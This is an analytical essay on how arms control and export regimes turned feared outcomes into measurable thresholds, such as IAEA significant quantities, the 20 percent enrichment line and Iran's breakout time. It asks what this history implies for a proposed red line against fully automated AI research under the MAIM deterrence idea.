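# How arms control turned vague concepts into measurable thresholds, and what carries over to automated AI research

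## How a feared outcome becomes a measurable threshold

In arms control, states agree to limit the weapons they develop, build, hold or use. Export controls restrict what a state's own companies may sell abroad, so that other countries find such weapons harder to make. Both usually start from a fear that nobody can measure directly. A government worries that a neighbour is "close to a bomb", or that a computer on its way to a rival is "militarily useful", but inspectors and customs officers cannot apply such phrases. Since the 1960s, negotiators have replaced them with things people can count, time or look up, such as kilograms of plutonium, months to a weapon, kilotons of explosive yield, lists of chemicals, the range and payload of a missile, and the speed of a computer.

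AI now raises the same problem. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed that states deter one another from "destabilizing AI projects" by threatening to sabotage such projects, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They fear superintelligence, which is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that had it alone might develop weapons that undo nuclear deterrence, or might lose control of what it had built. The threatened responses escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then physical strikes, and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. In its minimal form, MAIM needs no treaty, because each state acts when it judges a rival's project to be an imminent threat.

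Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave an example of such a project in a post on X: "A fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research". The proposal's term for this is an "intelligence recursion". In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) again define it as fully autonomous AI research and development, as distinct from today's AI-assisted kind, and defend this definition as a useful red line.

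Neither the proposal nor the post explains how anyone would measure it. Hendrycks and Khoja write that disruption would clearly be warranted if "a huge fleet of AIs" in a rival state were engineering the next generation of AI fully autonomously, but they give no size for the fleet and no test for autonomy. Suppose a laboratory runs 5,000 AI agents that propose, code and analyse experiments, while forty people choose among the proposals. It is unclear whether that counts as fully automated, or whether it would if only four people made the choices, or if those four approved everything by default. A foreign intelligence service would have to decide without access to the laboratory. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without exact lines, which is a separate dispute, but even they reject "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as a trigger because the term is too vacuous to shape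 a rival's expectations.

### The chain from outcome to consequence

Arms controllers who wanted a workable number have had to take six steps. They start with the feared outcome and identify a precondition for it. They then choose something observable to stand in for that precondition, put a number on it, agree on how to measure it, and attach a consequence.

A *proxy* is something measurable that stands in for the outcome a rule is meant to prevent. A *threshold* is the value of the proxy at which a duty, a ban or a response begins. *Verification* means gathering evidence and using it to judge whether a party is following the rule.

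Nuclear safeguards show how a feared outcome becomes a measurable threshold. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make any. Intentions and blueprints are easy to hide, but a bomb requires fissile material such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium (uranium with 20 percent or more of the isotope uranium-235). Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) therefore watch the material. In the IAEA's model agreement with these states, the objective is "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" from peaceful use. The objective clause gives no number, but the agency's safeguards glossary puts a significant quantity of plutonium at 8 kilograms (IAEA 2022). According to its foreword, the glossary has no legal status.

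The measuring rule is a form of bookkeeping called material accountancy. Suppose a plant begins the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships out 50. It should hold 90. If a stock-take finds 89.5, half a kilogram is unaccounted for, and the inspectors have to ask whether measurement error could explain the gap. The model agreement requires the agency to report the missing amount for each accounting area, along with the limits of accuracy of that figure.

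If the IAEA's Board of Governors finds that the agency cannot verify that there has been no diversion, the Board may report the matter to the UN Security Council. It does not have to prove that anyone diverted anything, which puts some of the burden on the inspected state. Before reporting, however, the IAEA text requires the Board to weigh how much assurance the inspections have given and to let the state offer reassurance.

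Setting the AI proposal beside this example makes the gap easy to see.

| Link | Nuclear safeguards | Automated AI research as a red line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feared outcome | A state without nuclear weapons builds one | A rival gains dominance through AI, or loses control of it |
| Necessary precondition | Fissile material | An intelligence recursion (the "most plausible" path, not the only one) |
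| Observable proxy | Nuclear material missing from peaceful use | None |
| Number | 8 kg of plutonium | "Thousands" of AIs, as an example |
| Measuring rule | Material accountancy | None; espionage, perhaps later inspection |
| Consequence | The Board may report to the Security Council | Sabotage, in rising steps |

The AI column has a fear at the top and a severe response at the bottom, with little in between. Its second link is also weaker than the nuclear one. A nuclear weapon physically requires fissile material, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja call a recursion only the most plausible path to AI dominance, so a state could in principle reach the feared outcome by another route without ever crossing the line.

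The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that wants states to forestall advanced AI development altogether. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), it argues that successful deterrence requires, among other things, a red line that a state must cross to take the unwanted action, and that the deterring state can monitor and communicate clearly. MIRI found the MAIM red line inadequate, partly because a state can advance in steps so small that none of them justifies a response, a tactic known as "salami slicing". AI systems speed up AI researchers gradually, with no particular day on which assistance becomes automation.

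Nuclear inspectors also face salami slicing, which the IAEA calls protracted diversion, in which small removals add up to a significant quantity over one accounting period. Material accountancy has some chance of catching this because it can total the removals in kilograms, and a hundred thefts of 80 grams add up to as much as a single 8-kilogram theft. Steps toward automated AI research can't be totaled this way because there is no agreed unit for measuring them.

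Even so, the IAEA concedes that nuclear verification cannot give absolute assurance. It aims to provide "credible assurances" and to deter violations through the risk of early detection. In an older account of its safeguards, the agency compares itself to an international auditor whose reports help dispel distrust between states. An auditor can do this without catching every fraud, as long as records exist and there are agreed rules for keeping them.

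### Two kinds of error

A threshold can catch harmless activity or miss dangerous activity, and moving it usually reduces one error while increasing the other. If inspectors treated every missing gram of plutonium as a diversion, ordinary measurement error would constantly cause false alarms. If they waited until 100 kilograms were missing, a state could take enough for a dozen bombs before anyone reacted. Drafters can use exemptions to avoid catching some harmless activity. The model safeguards agreement has several, including one that requires the IAEA, on request, to exempt material that a state uses in gram quantities as a sensing component in instruments.

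Poison gas is the standard example of the second error. Lamberth and Scharre recount in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that before the First World War states had outlawed gas only when it was delivered by projectiles. At the Second Battle of Ypres in 1915, Germany released chlorine from canisters, which the wording technically allowed. The drafters had foreseen the danger but tied their rule to the container, which was incidental.

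Negotiators sometimes knowingly set a limit that covers more than the weapons they fear, because a broader limit can be easier to verify. Several Cold War treaties limited or banned whole classes of missiles, including conventional ones, although the parties were concerned about nuclear warheads. Lamberth and Scharre explain that a limit on nuclear-armed missiles alone would have been harder to verify.

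How much of each kind of error a regime can tolerate depends on what happens when a threshold is crossed. If a company only has to file a declaration, a false alarm creates some unnecessary paperwork. In export licensing, a false alarm means a lost sale. Under MAIM, it could lead to an attack on a country that hadn't done what its rivals feared, so a threshold good enough for a reporting requirement might be reckless to use as a trigger for sabotage.

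### Treaties, agreements and informal regimes

People who propose limits on AI often call these older rules precedents. The word covers arrangements with very different legal standing.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons for every party, including the United States and China, and subjects each party to inspection.

The IAEA applies safeguards under agreements with states, and the NPT makes such an agreement compulsory for states without nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China, have instead made what the IAEA calls voluntary offers, under which the agency picks facilities from a list that the state itself has drawn up.

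The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974 and brought into force in 1990, forbids underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was a set of political commitments that the Security Council endorsed. Its negotiators used breakout time as a yardstick. Breakout time is the estimated time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb.

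The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) and the Wassenaar Arrangement are export-control regimes, informal arrangements in which states coordinate what they license for export. Seven industrialised countries founded the MTCR in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and it now has 35 members. The MTCR describes itself as "an informal political understanding" that imposes no legally binding obligations and has no regime-wide provisions for compliance or verification. Each member applies the common guidelines through its own laws and at its own discretion. Wassenaar, which dates from 1996, works similarly for conventional arms and for dual-use goods, which are civilian goods, such as computers, that also have military uses. China is not a member of either regime.

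The MTCR's range-and-payload figure is good evidence that suppliers can agree on a technical limit for what they sell to others, but poor evidence that a state would accept the same limit on what it builds at home, or let a rival's inspectors check. A red line on automated AI research between the United States and China would need both domestic limits and inspections by the rival, at least in its more stable forms. The test ban treaty is a closer precedent than the export regimes because it bound two rivals over their own conduct. IAEA safeguards are technically detailed but a less direct precedent, because the states that now lead in AI never had to accept them on the same terms as other states.

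Lamberth and Scharre find that the legal status of an arms control agreement has had little effect on whether it succeeded. Belligerents in the First World War broke binding rules on gas, while Lamberth and Scharre count the MTCR, which is not legally binding, as a success. They attribute compliance mainly to reciprocity, the fear that others will respond in kind. Binding agreements also don't always provide for inspections. The treaty banning anti-personnel mines requires no formal inspections, and under the SALT I treaty on strategic arms each superpower relied on its own intelligence to check compliance. A precedent's legal status is therefore less informative than who accepted a limit on their own behaviour and who could check that it was kept.

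Arms control treaties are also in poor shape. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, note that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear arms, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. The NPT review conference that year failed to agree on a final document, and its negotiators had cut every reference to AI from the draft. Shaw, Herzog and Potter argue that AI fits badly with treaties on capabilities that states can "define, limit, and monitor", because its most important effects may come through the systems it changes rather than through countable objects. They are mainly concerned with AI's effect on nuclear and biological weapons, but the difficulty applies at least as much to a limit on AI research itself.

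### Four tests for a proxy

The old regimes differ in subject and in law, but the same four questions can be put to the proxy in each of them.

The proxy must be observable to someone other than the party under the limit, through inspectors, satellites, seismometers or spies. This is harder for AI because, as Lamberth and Scharre point out, a weapon that runs on sophisticated software can look just like one that does not. Inspections also carry a security risk, since one that reassures a rival may show that rival where to strike. MIRI identified a further problem with MAIM, which is that its reasoning is circular. Its proponents hope that the threat of sabotage will give states the leverage to demand inspections, but a state that cannot already see whether a rival has crossed the threshold has trouble making that threat credible.

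A threshold for fissile material is closely tied to the feared outcome, while one for a whole class of missiles is tied more loosely. Thresholds that are easier to observe are often less closely tied to the outcome. MIRI would move the AI threshold back to the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, both of which are much easier to observe than what the chips are doing. MIRI deliberately accepts the first kind of error here, since this would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. A threshold at recursive self-improvement itself would be more closely tied to the feared outcome but would leave very little time to respond.

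A proxy based on the physics of plutonium has stayed valid since 1945 because the physics has not changed, but most proxies become outdated. The Hague Convention of 1907 prohibited the bombardment of "undefended" cities, and its drafters did not foresee how weak air defences would be against bombers. Limits on computing power become outdated even faster. Lamberth and Scharre cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. Those twelve halvings amount to a factor of about 4,000, so a limit set in 2012 would have allowed far more capable systems by 2021. States avoided this problem with laser weapons by banning those designed to blind people instead of limiting laser power.

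One test of a threshold is how hard it is to sidestep. At Ypres, staying within the letter of the rule took only a change of container. To get around nuclear accountancy, a state has to build and hide an enrichment or reprocessing plant, which takes years and may give it away. Limits on software are much easier to sidestep. Lamberth and Scharre warn that if a permitted system differs from a banned one only in its code, a state can install an update after inspectors leave.

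## How much nuclear material counts as enough for a bomb

Nuclear material does well on those four tests, because inspectors can weigh it and nobody can build a nuclear weapon without it. But the central number in nuclear safeguards, the significant quantity (SQ), depends a good deal on inspection budgets and measuring instruments as well as on physics.

The IAEA defines an SQ as a rough amount at which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". Its 2022 glossary gives these values:

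| Material | One significant quantity | Class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium (with less than 80 percent plutonium-238) | 8 kg | Direct use |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg | Direct use |
| Highly enriched uranium (HEU) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Direct use |
| Uranium below 20 percent enrichment | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium) | Indirect use |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | Indirect use |

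A state could use direct-use material in a weapon as it is, but it would first have to enrich indirect-use material further or transmute it in a reactor. The significant quantity (SQ) values for enriched uranium count only the uranium-235, so one SQ of highly enriched uranium is 125 kilograms of metal at 20 percent enrichment but about 28 kilograms at 90 percent.

The glossary distinguishes an SQ from a critical mass, which is the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. A critical mass varies with the material's shape, density and surroundings. An SQ is an administrative figure that includes an allowance for the material a state would unavoidably lose in processing and manufacture.

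A bomb can be made with less than one significant quantity (SQ) of nuclear material. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, three-quarters of an SQ. Moore (2025) complains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that people often describe the SQ as the minimum a bomb requires.

These values come from outside the model safeguards agreement. According to Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group of safeguards experts spent several years working them out. In 1977 it gave the agency figures for significant quantities, detection times, and the probabilities of detecting a diversion and of a false alarm. The group called its figures provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not requirements. The agency still uses the same quantities almost fifty years later.

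### From a quantity to an inspection schedule

The IAEA's inspection goal for a plant has a quantity part and a timeliness part. Inspectors need to be able to conclude that no significant quantity (SQ) of nuclear material has gone missing over an accounting period. They also need to inspect often enough between stock-takes to notice if someone removes a whole SQ at once.

How often inspectors need to check depends on how quickly a state could turn stolen material into metal parts for a weapon, which the agency calls the conversion time. The table lists the glossary's conversion times beside the standard timeliness goals, which Cochran quotes from an earlier edition.

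| Starting material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium or HEU metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| Unirradiated plutonium or HEU in compounds and mixtures | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| Plutonium or HEU in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium below 20 percent; thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

Inspectors therefore need to check separated plutonium about once a month, spent fuel every three months, and ordinary reactor fuel once a year.

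The conversion times rest on pessimistic assumptions. The agency assumes that the state has already built every facility it needs, rehearsed the work with substitute materials, and finished and tested the rest of the weapon. It does not count the time needed to move the material or assemble the device. Inspectors can therefore set a schedule without guessing at a government's intentions or skill.

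But the goals do not follow strictly from these times. Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, thought 7 to 10 days a reasonable estimate for metal and found the one-month goal "puzzling". A state that removed plutonium metal just after an inspection could have finished parts about three weeks before the next one. He also thought a month was far too short for diplomacy, because the agency's staff would barely have time to write a report for the Board of Governors, and the Board would not have time to go to the Security Council. He added that tight resources and resistance from member states kept inspections less frequent than even these goals required.

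The agency has since loosened the link between material and schedule. It may accept longer intervals if it has concluded that a state has no undeclared material or activities. Since 2014, it has also studied the routes by which a state might obtain a weapon before drawing up any plan for that state. These plans still use the SQ as their unit, and the glossary defines an acquisition path as a sequence of steps toward one SQ in metallic form.

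### What a plant's books can show

A threshold in kilograms is only useful if inspectors can measure to within a few kilograms. At a store of sealed containers, they can count the containers and check the seals. Measuring is much harder at a reprocessing plant, which chops up spent fuel, dissolves it in acid and separates the plutonium. For most of that process, the material is a highly radioactive liquid behind thick shielding.

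Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Spent fuel from ordinary power reactors is about 1 percent plutonium, so a plant of that size would handle about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. According to Cochran, the gap between book and measured inventory at reprocessing plants is 0.5 to 1 percent of throughput. If the uncertainty is 1 percent, the standard error of the annual balance (the typical size of its random error) is 80 kilograms, or ten SQs.

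Suppose the inspectors will tolerate a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and want a 95 percent chance of catching a real loss. If errors follow the usual bell curve, they must set the alarm 1.645 standard errors above zero, at a shortfall of 132 kilograms. Any lower, and measurement error alone would set it off more than one year in twenty. A real loss then has to exceed the alarm level by another 1.645 standard errors if the inspectors are to catch it 95 percent of the time. This gives

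smallest reliably detectable loss = (1.645 + 1.645) × standard error = 3.29 × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg,

or about 33 SQs. If someone took exactly one SQ, the alarm would sound about 6 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent if nobody had taken anything.

By the same formula, inspectors would need a standard error of no more than 8 ÷ 3.29, or about 2.4 kilograms, to detect a loss of 8 kilograms. On a throughput of 8 tonnes, that is 0.03 percent, about 33 times more precise than the measurements at the plant in the example.

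The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study for the US Congress, similarly found that conventional accountancy could not give high confidence of detecting the loss of one bomb's worth of plutonium a year at plants processing much more than about 100 tonnes of spent fuel. A plant at that limit handles about a tonne of plutonium, and the test above would require an uncertainty of 0.24 percent.

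Balancing the books more often makes sudden losses easier to detect. With a monthly balance, the example plant would have only 667 kilograms of plutonium to account for each time, and a 1 percent error would be 6.7 kilograms. Inspectors could then reliably detect a sudden loss of about 22 kilograms, ignoring the error in measuring what is still inside the pipes and tanks. Slow losses are harder to detect. Random errors partly cancel out over a year, but a constant bias does not. If a plant's instruments understated the incoming plutonium by just 0.1 percent, 8 kilograms a year could disappear without showing up in the accounts.

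Besides auditing the books, inspectors use seals and cameras, check the plant's design during construction, and monitor transfers between tanks. The Office of Technology Assessment thought these measures made an important contribution that was very hard to quantify. In 1995 the IAEA had neither shown that it could safeguard a plant of Rokkasho's size to its usual standard nor considered that it might be unable to. The SQ has a firm definition, but at the largest plants the claim that inspectors would notice one missing therefore depends partly on judgement.

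### The argument over 8 kilograms

In August 1994, after German police seized smuggled nuclear material, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) asked the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to cut its significant quantities for direct-use material about eightfold, to 1 kilogram for plutonium and 3 kilograms for uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Cochran and Paine (1995), in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, set out the NRDC's case and reprinted some of the replies.

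Cochran and Paine argued that American weapon designers had known since about 1950 how to build a bomb with far less than 8 kilograms of plutonium, and that much of this knowledge had since become public. The IAEA defended its thresholds by saying that they concerned a state's first bomb, and that only states with nuclear weapons had such techniques. Cochran and Paine answered that safeguards also covered countries as technically advanced as Japan and Germany. They objected to the allowance for manufacturing losses too, since a state could recover much of the lost material. They thought a prudent threshold would be well below the minimum needed for a weapon, because a state could take a little from each of several plants.

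The NRDC also worried about people outside the IAEA using the number, which was designed for scheduling inspections, as a rule of thumb for counting weapons. When the CIA estimated that North Korea had separated 8 to 9 kilograms of plutonium, officials took this to mean one or two bombs. The NRDC said it could mean five or more with better techniques.

The IAEA accepted much of the physics. Its spokesman, David Kyd, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the agency had known for some time that its estimates were too high. "We are in the hands of our member states", he said, and they set the benchmarks. At the time, the agency was spending $68 million a year on inspecting nuclear facilities, and Kyd thought this could easily double if it had to account for smaller losses.

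Bruno Pellaud, the head of safeguards, gave the formal reply. He wrote that the agency had reviewed the values repeatedly, weighing the mass and type of material, the availability of weapons technology and the cost of safeguards, and had each time found too little reason to change them. He also denied that the SQ worked like a tripwire, since inspectors have some chance of detecting a diversion of any size, and that chance rises with the amount diverted.

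Pellaud's argument is statistically sound but less reassuring than he may have intended. At the 8-tonne plant, the chance of an alarm also rises smoothly, but only from 5 percent with nothing missing to 6 percent with a whole SQ missing. A lower SQ would not have made the instruments more accurate, though. To detect the loss of 1 kilogram a year at that plant, inspectors would need a precision of about 0.004 percent.

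Lowering the significant quantity (SQ) of plutonium from 8 kilograms to 1 would have had more effect at smaller plants. Cochran and Paine describe a fuel factory where about 15 kilograms of plutonium a year gets stuck in the equipment and operators can measure the build-up to within 10 percent. After five years the build-up is 75 kilograms, give or take 7.5, and an agency using an 8-kilogram SQ would become seriously concerned around then. With a 1-kilogram SQ, it would have to ask for a shutdown and clean-out within the first year.

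The nuclear industry saw that implication. An official at the American subsidiary of British Nuclear Fuels, which extracted plutonium from spent fuel, said the NRDC's "hidden agenda" was to shut down reprocessing. She added that no one had ever diverted material from a safeguarded site.

Weapons experts disagreed about whether to lower the plutonium value. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long advised the US government, wanted it cut to 4 kilograms or somewhat less. Carson Mark, who had run weapon design at the Los Alamos laboratory, thought a lower official figure would be a "self-deluding mistake", because a terrorist group might not be able to do what expert designers could.

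The US Energy Department had by then lowered its own estimate of the plutonium needed for a small weapon to 4 kilograms. Moore calls this the "DOE SQ" and attributes the difference to other assumptions about the adversary. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian plants, required its tightest security from anyone holding 2 kilograms of plutonium or 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in HEU. There is some reason for the numbers to differ, because a guard force has to stop a single theft, whereas the IAEA has to schedule visits to hundreds of plants. But if a 4-kilogram weapon is possible, the possibility of a bomb "cannot be excluded" at 5, 6 or 7 kilograms, so the IAEA's value fits its own definition only for a state with limited skills.

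Moore explains why the value has nevertheless stayed the same. If the agency halved the SQ for plutonium, inspectors would have to visit about twice as often. That would have a huge effect on the agency, which he describes as chronically underfunded, so any proposal to change the number leads member states to argue about money. He accepts that the present value leaves an arguable "hole" in the system, and he wants governments to acknowledge it and keep assessing the risk.

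### How 20 percent became the line

The IAEA's table also sets a threshold between indirect-use and direct-use uranium, at an enrichment of 20 percent. A tonne of fresh fuel at 19.75 percent contains 2.6 SQs and falls under the one-year goal. At 20 percent, a tonne would contain 8 SQs and fall under the one-month goal, although the two fuels are almost identical.

The values are also coarse below 20 percent enrichment. The IAEA sets the significant quantity (SQ) at 75 kilograms of uranium-235 for everything from reactor fuel at 3 percent to fuel just under 20 percent. Cochran calculated that a state could further enrich one SQ at the top of that range to get enough weapons-grade uranium for about three SQs of highly enriched uranium (HEU).

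In *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium*, Brown and Glaser trace this limit to a 1954 memorandum by Lawrence Hafstad, who directed reactor development at the US Atomic Energy Commission. President Eisenhower had just offered to share peaceful nuclear technology under his Atoms for Peace programme. Under a policy directive, fuel for exported research reactors should be "of less than weapons grade", but no one had officially defined that term.

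Drawing on information from Los Alamos, Hafstad judged that uranium enriched to 10 percent or less was safe in any quantity. He thought a weapon made from 20 percent enriched uranium would "require the utmost ingenuity", but he did not rule it out. He therefore recommended a cap on how much uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent any one country could hold. The cap fell as enrichment rose, reaching 31 kilograms at 20 percent.

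Hafstad favored a limit of 20 percent over 10 percent because reactors perform better with richer fuel. American research reactors used weapons-grade uranium, and a reactor using 20 percent enriched fuel would need only about 20 to 25 percent more uranium-235. He expected the lower enrichment to add little expense and barely reduce a reactor's usefulness. The 20 percent limit was a compromise between reactor performance and weapons risk, and the cap on quantity was meant to limit the remaining risk.

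The cap did not last. Hafstad had assumed that most customers would want very small reactors, but American companies soon sold larger ones whose cores each held 20 to 30 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 percent. A country with two of these reactors, or one plus some stored spent fuel, would exceed its allowance. In 1958 the United States dropped the enrichment limit as well and began exporting weapons-grade fuel, almost 18 tonnes by 1978.

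India's first nuclear test in 1974 brought back the 20 percent enrichment limit, according to *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability*, a note from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts. From 1978 a US programme developed fuels below 20 percent so that research reactors could stop using highly enriched uranium (HEU). But Brown and Glaser found that nobody revived the cap on quantity. By 1980 an international study described enrichment of 20 percent or less as "a fully adequate isotopic barrier" to weapons use, a claim Hafstad had not made.

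### Reactor fuel at 19.75 percent

The missing cap mattered little while only research reactors used uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent. Ordinary power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent. But many newer designs need hundreds or thousands of kilograms of high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which is enriched to between 10 and just under 20 percent.

In *Science*, Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) explain why most designers choose 19.75 percent, a figure with no special significance in the physics of the fuel. More uranium-235 almost always makes a reactor easier to design, and very small reactors use neutrons so inefficiently that they need HALEU to start. Designers might go higher for engineering reasons, but governments discourage HEU because of its use in weapons. They therefore stop just below 20 percent, where HEU begins, presumably leaving the last quarter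 of a percent as a margin for measurement error.

Kemp and colleagues argue that the practical limit for weapons is lower, at about 12 percent enrichment. They estimate that between several hundred kilograms and a tonne of fuel enriched to 19.75 percent could produce an explosion at least as large as the one at Hiroshima, so a single reactor might hold enough for a bomb. They acknowledge that such a weapon would be heavy and difficult to design, but see no convincing reason why it could not work. They warn that if HALEU became a standard fuel without restrictions, countries that held it could be "only days away from a bomb".

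They recommend limiting power reactor fuel to 10 to 12 percent enrichment, which they say would let many designs go ahead at modest extra cost. Failing that, they say governments should protect large quantities of HALEU as they protect HEU and plutonium. Under present US and international rules, HALEU is never classed above Category II, where the aim is to detect a theft early, whereas Category I requires guards to prevent one.

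The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body with more than 10,000 members, replied in an open letter. It pointed out that research reactors around the world had used HALEU for more than 60 years with no evidence of attempted diversion. It said that engineering a HALEU weapon would be highly complex, and impossible with some fuel types, and it dismissed the paper's unclassified estimates as largely meaningless. It also argued that the United States should not change an international threshold on its own, and objected that the paper called for a review while stating what the review should conclude.

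The complaint about acting alone has some merit, since a lower American limit would not bind other suppliers. The 60-year record is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from research reactors, most of which hold tens of kilograms, while the dispute is about power reactors that hold far more. Hafstad drew the same distinction in his 1954 memorandum. Outsiders cannot settle whether a HALEU weapon is practical because the relevant studies are classified, and the American Nuclear Society itself deferred to the government on that point.

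In *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* (2025), Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists extends the argument of the *Science* paper he co-wrote. He cites public reports from US national laboratories that call the direct use of HALEU in weapons impractical but not impossible. He proposes Category I protection for any stock of HALEU containing about 20 kilograms or more of uranium-235, which is about a quarter of the IAEA's SQ for low-enriched uranium. Roughly 100 kilograms of fuel enriched to 19.75 percent would contain that much.

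That November the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) published Lyman's article on a newly declassified document from the late 1970s, when the IAEA was settling its categories. In the document, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission commented on a State Department cable about enriched uranium and IAEA safeguards. Lyman found that it reinforced the concerns about HALEU, and he called for an urgent international review of small reactors that need the fuel. In a passage that Moore quotes, Lyman recounts that the IAEA's first safeguards glossary, published in 1980, already classed uranium enriched to below 20 percent as indirect-use material with an SQ of 75 kilograms.

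In January 2025 Jill Hruby, then head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons and non-proliferation, responded to the *Science* article in a letter (NNSA, 2025). She wrote that the agency was "finalizing plans" to commission a report on HALEU from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. She also noted that NNSA's own evaluations were largely classified. IPFM reported that the study was likely to go ahead despite the change of administration that month, but no public version seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

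The fuel programme has kept growing. GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, reported in August 2026 that the Energy Department had awarded $1.8 billion to two companies to build HALEU capacity. A month earlier, according to World Nuclear News' *Radiant and NASA awarded US HALEU allocations* (2026), the department made its third round of HALEU allocations, to NASA for a nuclear-powered mission to Mars and to a company building a small reactor for the US Air Force. Kemp and colleagues had asked for independent experts to check any government study, because the department would be judging the risks of fuel it was paying for. NNSA's non-proliferation office now supplies some of that fuel itself by diluting surplus HEU to make HALEU for industry, according to NNSA's *DNN Sentinel* (2026).

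## Breakout time, or how fast a state could make bomb material

The significant quantity (SQ) helps the IAEA schedule its inspections. The governments that negotiated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran were also concerned about whether they would have time to stop Iran if it expelled the inspectors and raced for a bomb. Breakout time expresses this concern as the number of months Iran would need to make one bomb's worth of weapons-grade material.

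For uranium, analysts estimate breakout time by dividing the enrichment work a state still has to do by the amount its machines can do in a year. A state with a larger stock of enriched uranium has less work left, and one with more or better machines gets through it faster.

### Why negotiators settled on one year

*What Does a One Year "Breakout" Really Mean?* (Chin and Lincy, 2015) traces the one-year benchmark to a January 2014 interview with Gary Samore, who had recently left as President Obama's coordinator on weapons of mass destruction. Samore said a year's notice would give the United States "more than enough time to destroy the facility". By October, Secretary of State John Kerry was describing a minimum of one year as the goal, without mentioning force. In early 2015, the British foreign secretary called the one-year minimum the "key red line" for the six powers in the talks (the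 United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China).

The year had to be long enough to detect a violation, try new sanctions and, if those failed, take military action. Chin and Lincy doubted that sanctions could work so quickly, and concluded that the benchmark relied on the threat of force. In *The Iran Time Bomb*, an op-ed that the Bahraini think tank Derasat republished, former CIA director Michael Hayden and two co-writers warned that officials would use up part of the year confirming that the evidence was sound.

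In March 2015 a reporter asked a senior American official why the goal was one year rather than nine or fifteen months. According to PJ Media's *What's the Diplomatic Breakout Time for Stopping an Iranian Bomb?* (2015), an opinion column critical of the talks, the official first said the decision was so old that someone would have to look it up, then cited "very complicated calculations" based on classified information. Officials can calculate how long a breakout would take under given limits, but not how long governments need to respond, so the choice of a year was a political judgement.

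The technical part was better supported. Each of the six powers had its own model and kept the details from the others, but a US official said they got "remarkably similar results" when testing the same proposals, according to a transcript in Iran Watch's *Senior Administration Officials Discuss Iran Nuclear Talks (Excerpts)* (2015).

*US Political Breakout Demand Could Derail Iran Nuclear Talks* (Common Dreams, 2014) reports that Samore thought breakout time made no sense as a basis for negotiations. He still expected it to be "the test for any deal" because negotiators had no other way to measure a deal.

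### Counting the work of enrichment

Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Holdren explains in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* that a centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the heavier molecules drift outwards, leaving the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. One machine makes little difference, so operators connect hundreds or thousands of them.

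An enrichment plant divides its feed (F) into an enriched product (P) and a depleted remainder called tails (T). The separative work unit (SWU) measures how much sorting this takes. The standard formula relies on a "value function", which Grasso (2007), in *Nuclear Fuel Enrichment Basilar Concepts*, gives for material in which a fraction x is uranium-235:

V(x) = (1 − 2x) × ln[(1 − x) / x]

SWU = P × V(product) + T × V(tails) − F × V(feed)

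V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the material approaches purity in either one. Separative work is the total value of what comes out of the plant minus the value of what goes in.

One SQ of uranium at 90 percent enrichment weighs 27.8 kilograms. Suppose the feed is natural uranium at 0.711 percent and the operators leave 0.3 percent in the tails. Since no uranium disappears, the feed they need is

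F = 27.8 × (0.90 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003) ≈ 6,062 kg,

which leaves about 6,035 kilograms of tails. The value function is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed, so

SWU = (27.8 × 1.758) + (6,035 × 5.771) − (6,062 × 4.869) ≈ 5,360,

or roughly 5,400.

The deal let Iran enrich with 5,060 of its first-generation IR-1 centrifuges. If each performs about 1 SWU a year, together they need 5,360 ÷ 5,060 = 1.06 years, or nearly 13 months, to perform 5,360 SWU.

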